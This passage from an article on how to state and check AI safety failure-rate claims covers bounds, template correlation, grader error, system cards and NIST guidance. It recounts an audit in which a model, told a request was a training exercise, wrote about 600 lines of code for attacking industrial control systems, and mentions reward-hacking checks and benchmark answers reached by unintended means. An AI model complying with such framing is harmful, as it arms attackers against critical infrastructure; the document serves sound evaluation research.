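- If nothing is known about the correlation, only the 300 templates count as trials, and the bound is 6.3%.

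The choice of the beta-binomial model matters much less here. If most templates never failed and a few failed about 10% of the time, the bound would rise from 0.90% to 0.97%, still below the threshold. The testers could have avoided having to choose a model by writing 3,000 separate templates with one prompt each, which would have given a bound of 0.63%.

### The critic's version

A critic of the same company collects 2,000 real requests of these kinds, each from a different user who agreed to share it. People read the answers and confirm that 11 are failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.55%, and the exact 95% lower bound is 0.3%.

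The critic doesn't need to correct for the grader, because people confirmed every failure and any that they missed would only raise the true rate. But people who share their requests may not be typical users, so the critic still needs a linking assumption:

> With 95% confidence, at least 0.15% of the assistant's answers to requests of these kinds are failures. This assumes that the requests it fails on are at least half as common among all users as among users who share their requests, and that it responds to both groups the same way.

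The two claims are compatible, since the true rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.9%. The critic hasn't shown that the company should have held the assistant back. Even for the users who shared their requests, showing a rate above 1% would take about 29 failures in 2,000.

If the critic's lower bound had been above 0.9%, at least one of the claims would have been false. Each claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrong because of sampling error, so sampling error alone would produce such a conflict at most 10% of the time. A reader who finds a conflict should first suspect the assumptions, starting with the one that changed the figure most, which in the company's claim is the limit of four.

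### What a claim has to state

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm before using the result in a safety case. A shorter list is enough to reproduce the company's claim:

| Item | Entry for the company's claim |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, system prompt and temperature |
| Failure | The written definition and the harm it stands for |
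| Trial unit | One answer to one prompt |
| Number of trials, *n* | 3,000 prompts, from 300 templates |
| Number of failures, *k* | 0 |
| Dependence | Correlation of at most 0.1 within templates, from an earlier test |
| Grader error | Caught 45 of 50 known failures |
| Bound | At most 0.9%, one-sided, with 95% confidence overall |
| Threshold | 1%, fixed before the test |
| Linking assumption | Same behaviour, no new kinds of request, and no request more than four times as frequent |

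Kaur's template also includes most of these items. It requires *n* and *k* to be in the same unit and calls for two upper bounds, one from the raw counts and one adjusted for dependence. Publishing both would have shown at once that correlation within templates raised the company's bound from 0.10% to 0.14%.

Other fields describe how hard the test was. The developer reports how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, whether the tested model responds consistently when the tester rewords a request, and how well attacks from outside the test set work. If failures may be too rare for any benchmark of practical size to detect, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

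The template has no field for the grader's error rates, although accounting for them alone raised the company's bound by a quarter. It includes a field for the distance between the test prompts and each kind of real traffic, but none for a linking assumption.

A template also can't stop a developer from choosing what to report after seeing the results. Kaur therefore recommends that developers publicly register the harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule in advance, and that independent bodies keep some test prompts under controlled access.

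### How developers' reports measure up

Only one result in the nine documents Kaur reviewed came with both counts, and none came with the information about dependence needed to interpret it. Kaur calls the review preliminary, but if it is representative, outsiders usually can't calculate a figure like the 0.10% in the first row of the table above, let alone correct it.

Other reports give counts that are too small to support their claims, like the underpowered evaluations that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi identified. For example, no successes in 100 attempts at a dangerous task supports only the claim that the success rate is "at most 3%", and a 1% policy threshold would require about three times as many attempts. They point out that regulations and voluntary commitments increasingly require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, but current practice rarely produces rigorous evidence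 that a capability is absent.

Critics of the reports that developers published in 2025 made the more basic complaint that developers often didn't say what result would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI concluded that its models didn't succeed often enough to be dangerous, but didn't say what success rate would be. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities and published its scores on six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Even with larger samples and confidence intervals, readers couldn't have checked either conclusion.

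The critics also showed how much a score can depend on what counts as a trial. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72, so neither figure means much without the number of attempts.

### How system cards word their rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives more of the necessary information than most of the documents above. It reports that the model responded harmlessly to requests that violate Anthropic's policies "99.64% (± 0.05%)" of the time, and lists the seven languages and two modes tested. The failure rate is therefore about 0.36%, with a range of 0.31% to 0.41%. Anthropic also states that it tested the final, released version of the model.

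The same figures by language have no error bars. The failure rate was 0.89% in English and 0.13% in Arabic, a ratio of almost seven. Anthropic describes the differences between languages as minimal, and the rates of harmless responses are all above 99%, but differences between rates so close to 100% are easier to see when restated as failure rates. Someone who uses the model only in English would do better to start from 0.89% than from the overall 0.36%.

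In a second, harder test, Anthropic used 70,000 generated prompts that violated its policies, and the model responded harmlessly 99.18% of the time, plus or minus 0.04 points. The table's caption doesn't give a confidence level, so readers have to infer it. If each prompt got one response in each of the two modes, the margin would be about 0.047 points at 95% confidence and 0.040 at 90%. The published margin fits 90% better. If that is the level used, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.86%.

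That margin is probably too narrow because the prompts aren't independent. Anthropic created several versions of each generated prompt by changing its style, much like the variants of a template. With ten versions of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the margin should be 38% wider. Even then, the margin is only about 0.05 points, so with this many prompts the difference between the test and real use is a much bigger concern.

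Opus 4.5 failed 0.72% of the time on the harder test, compared with 0.82% for its predecessor. Anthropic's card describes this difference as statistically significant, "particularly due to the large number of samples involved", and adds that a qualitative review found no meaningful difference in safety. Readers need both statements because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter.

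The card also shows why it helps to fix thresholds in advance. Anthropic had set threshold scores on automated AI research tasks. If a model scored below them, Anthropic could easily rule out the need for its next level of safeguards. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic still decided that the model didn't need those safeguards, based mainly on staff impressions of the model's work and a survey of employees. Because Anthropic had set the thresholds beforehand and said that the model had roughly reached them, readers can see that the decision no longer rests on the test scores.

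After publication, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 83.97% to 83.73%, because an improved check found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. The card's list of changes includes both scores, the reason for the correction, and the fact that Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so readers know that the other configurations' scores may contain similar errors.

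Some risks are too broad to measure by counting failures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether the model might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm later. It calls the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can't compare that with a numerical threshold, and they may understand "very low" quite differently. But a made-up probability would be no better, because it would suggest a measurement that nobody has made.

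The update is more useful where Anthropic admits what it doesn't know. Before training, Anthropic checks the model's practice tasks for flaws that would reward bad behaviour. The check caught many problems but missed some, and Anthropic says it has "not quantified the effectiveness" of the check, so readers know not to treat a clean result as strong evidence. The update also has a section on observations that could change the assessment, which the critics of the 2025 reports had asked for.

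### Official guidance

NIST released draft US guidance on automated benchmarks for language models in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark covers.

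The draft also suggests publishing results for each test item alongside the averages. If a test with 300 templates produced some failures, anyone could use the results for each template to estimate the correlation that the company had to assume. The draft treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice, which would let outsiders check the grader.

Researchers at Princeton University wanted the guidance to go further. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as averages, because a system that rarely fails but does great damage when it does fail may be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly. It also recommends running each task several times, because two systems that both succeed 70% of the time can fail in different ways. If a system always fails on the same tasks, a developer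 can fix or block those tasks, which isn't possible when the failures are unpredictable.

NIST followed the draft with a report on statistical models for benchmarks, in which it advises evaluators to state which statistical model they used and its assumptions. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider set of similar questions. A developer that reports "significantly fewer failures" therefore has to say whether it means on the fixed questions or on the wider set.

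The most detailed official advice comes from a group of government bodies that includes the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to:

- report standard errors or intervals;
- use a power analysis to choose the number of test items;
- compare automated graders with human judgments on a representative sample;
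- document and approve the experiments and a draft report before starting to test the model;
- report any sign in a model's output that it recognised the test.

It also warns against reporting results on the same items that the evaluator used to improve the test. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result, though it notes that a large test can use a smaller share for adjustments. If the company in the worked example had used three-quarters of its 3,000 items to adjust its prompts, only 750 would count as trials, and even the simplest bound would be 0.40% instead of 0.10%.

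However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote this advice mainly for capability tests. The document excludes refusal tests and other attempts to get around safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Claims about failure rates depend mainly on these. An evaluator can use the advice on graders and sample sizes, but needs other guidance on turning a clean test into a claim about deployment.

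### A clean test and a later failure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model refused 150 out of 150 malicious coding requests. Researchers later tested the same model with Petri, an auditing tool in which another model converses with it for up to 30 turns to try to provoke bad behaviour. When the request was presented as a training exercise, Opus 4.5 wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems.

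If the 150 requests were independent, the absence of failures supports the claim that the failure rate is at most 2% on single requests like those, at 95% confidence. The later failure doesn't contradict this, because a rate of up to 2% allows for some failures, and a long conversation with a persistent attacker is a different kind of trial from a single request.

The audit's overall figures don't contradict the system card's 2%, because the two cover different situations. The audit's grader flagged 25 of 204 conversations with Opus 4.5, and a second review, also by a model, confirmed 9 of them as violations of Anthropic's published principles for the model. Nine in 204 gives a 95% lower bound of 2.3%, which is above 2%. But most of those conversations had nothing to do with malicious code, and the auditing model had designed each one to put pressure on a particular principle. The 2.3% therefore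 applies at most to similar audits, and the 2% to single coding requests.

Only a fresh sample of the same kind could conflict with the first result. If someone sent the same model another 150 single requests like the first ones and it complied with eight, the lower bound on its compliance rate would be 2.7%. At least one of the two results would then have to come from an unlucky sample, a grading mistake or a change in the model or its settings.

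The audit does refute the broader claim that Opus 4.5 refuses all malicious coding requests, which a reader might take "100% refusal" to mean. One confirmed counterexample is enough to refute it. Anthropic could have prevented the misunderstanding by writing that the model refused all 150 requests and would therefore comply with at most 2% of single requests like them.

### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows in the text |
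|---|---|
| No number of trials | "0%" or "100%" appears without a count |
| A description turned into a prediction | "The model refused" in the results becomes "the model refuses" in the summary |
| Mixed units | The failures are prompts, but the total counts responses |
| Unlabelled margin | A "±" has no confidence level |
| Ignored dependence | The prompts come from templates or repeated samples, but the margin treats them as separate trials |
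| Unchecked grader | The report names the grading model but gives no comparison with human labels |
| Threshold chosen afterwards | The threshold first appears next to the result and is only slightly above it |
| Missing linking assumption | A benchmark result leads straight to a statement about "users" or "real-world use" |
| Weak attack | Red-teamers "found no way" to cause harm, but nobody says how often they succeed against a model known to be unsafe |
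| Comparison presented as a level | "Safer than the previous model" stands in for a failure rate |
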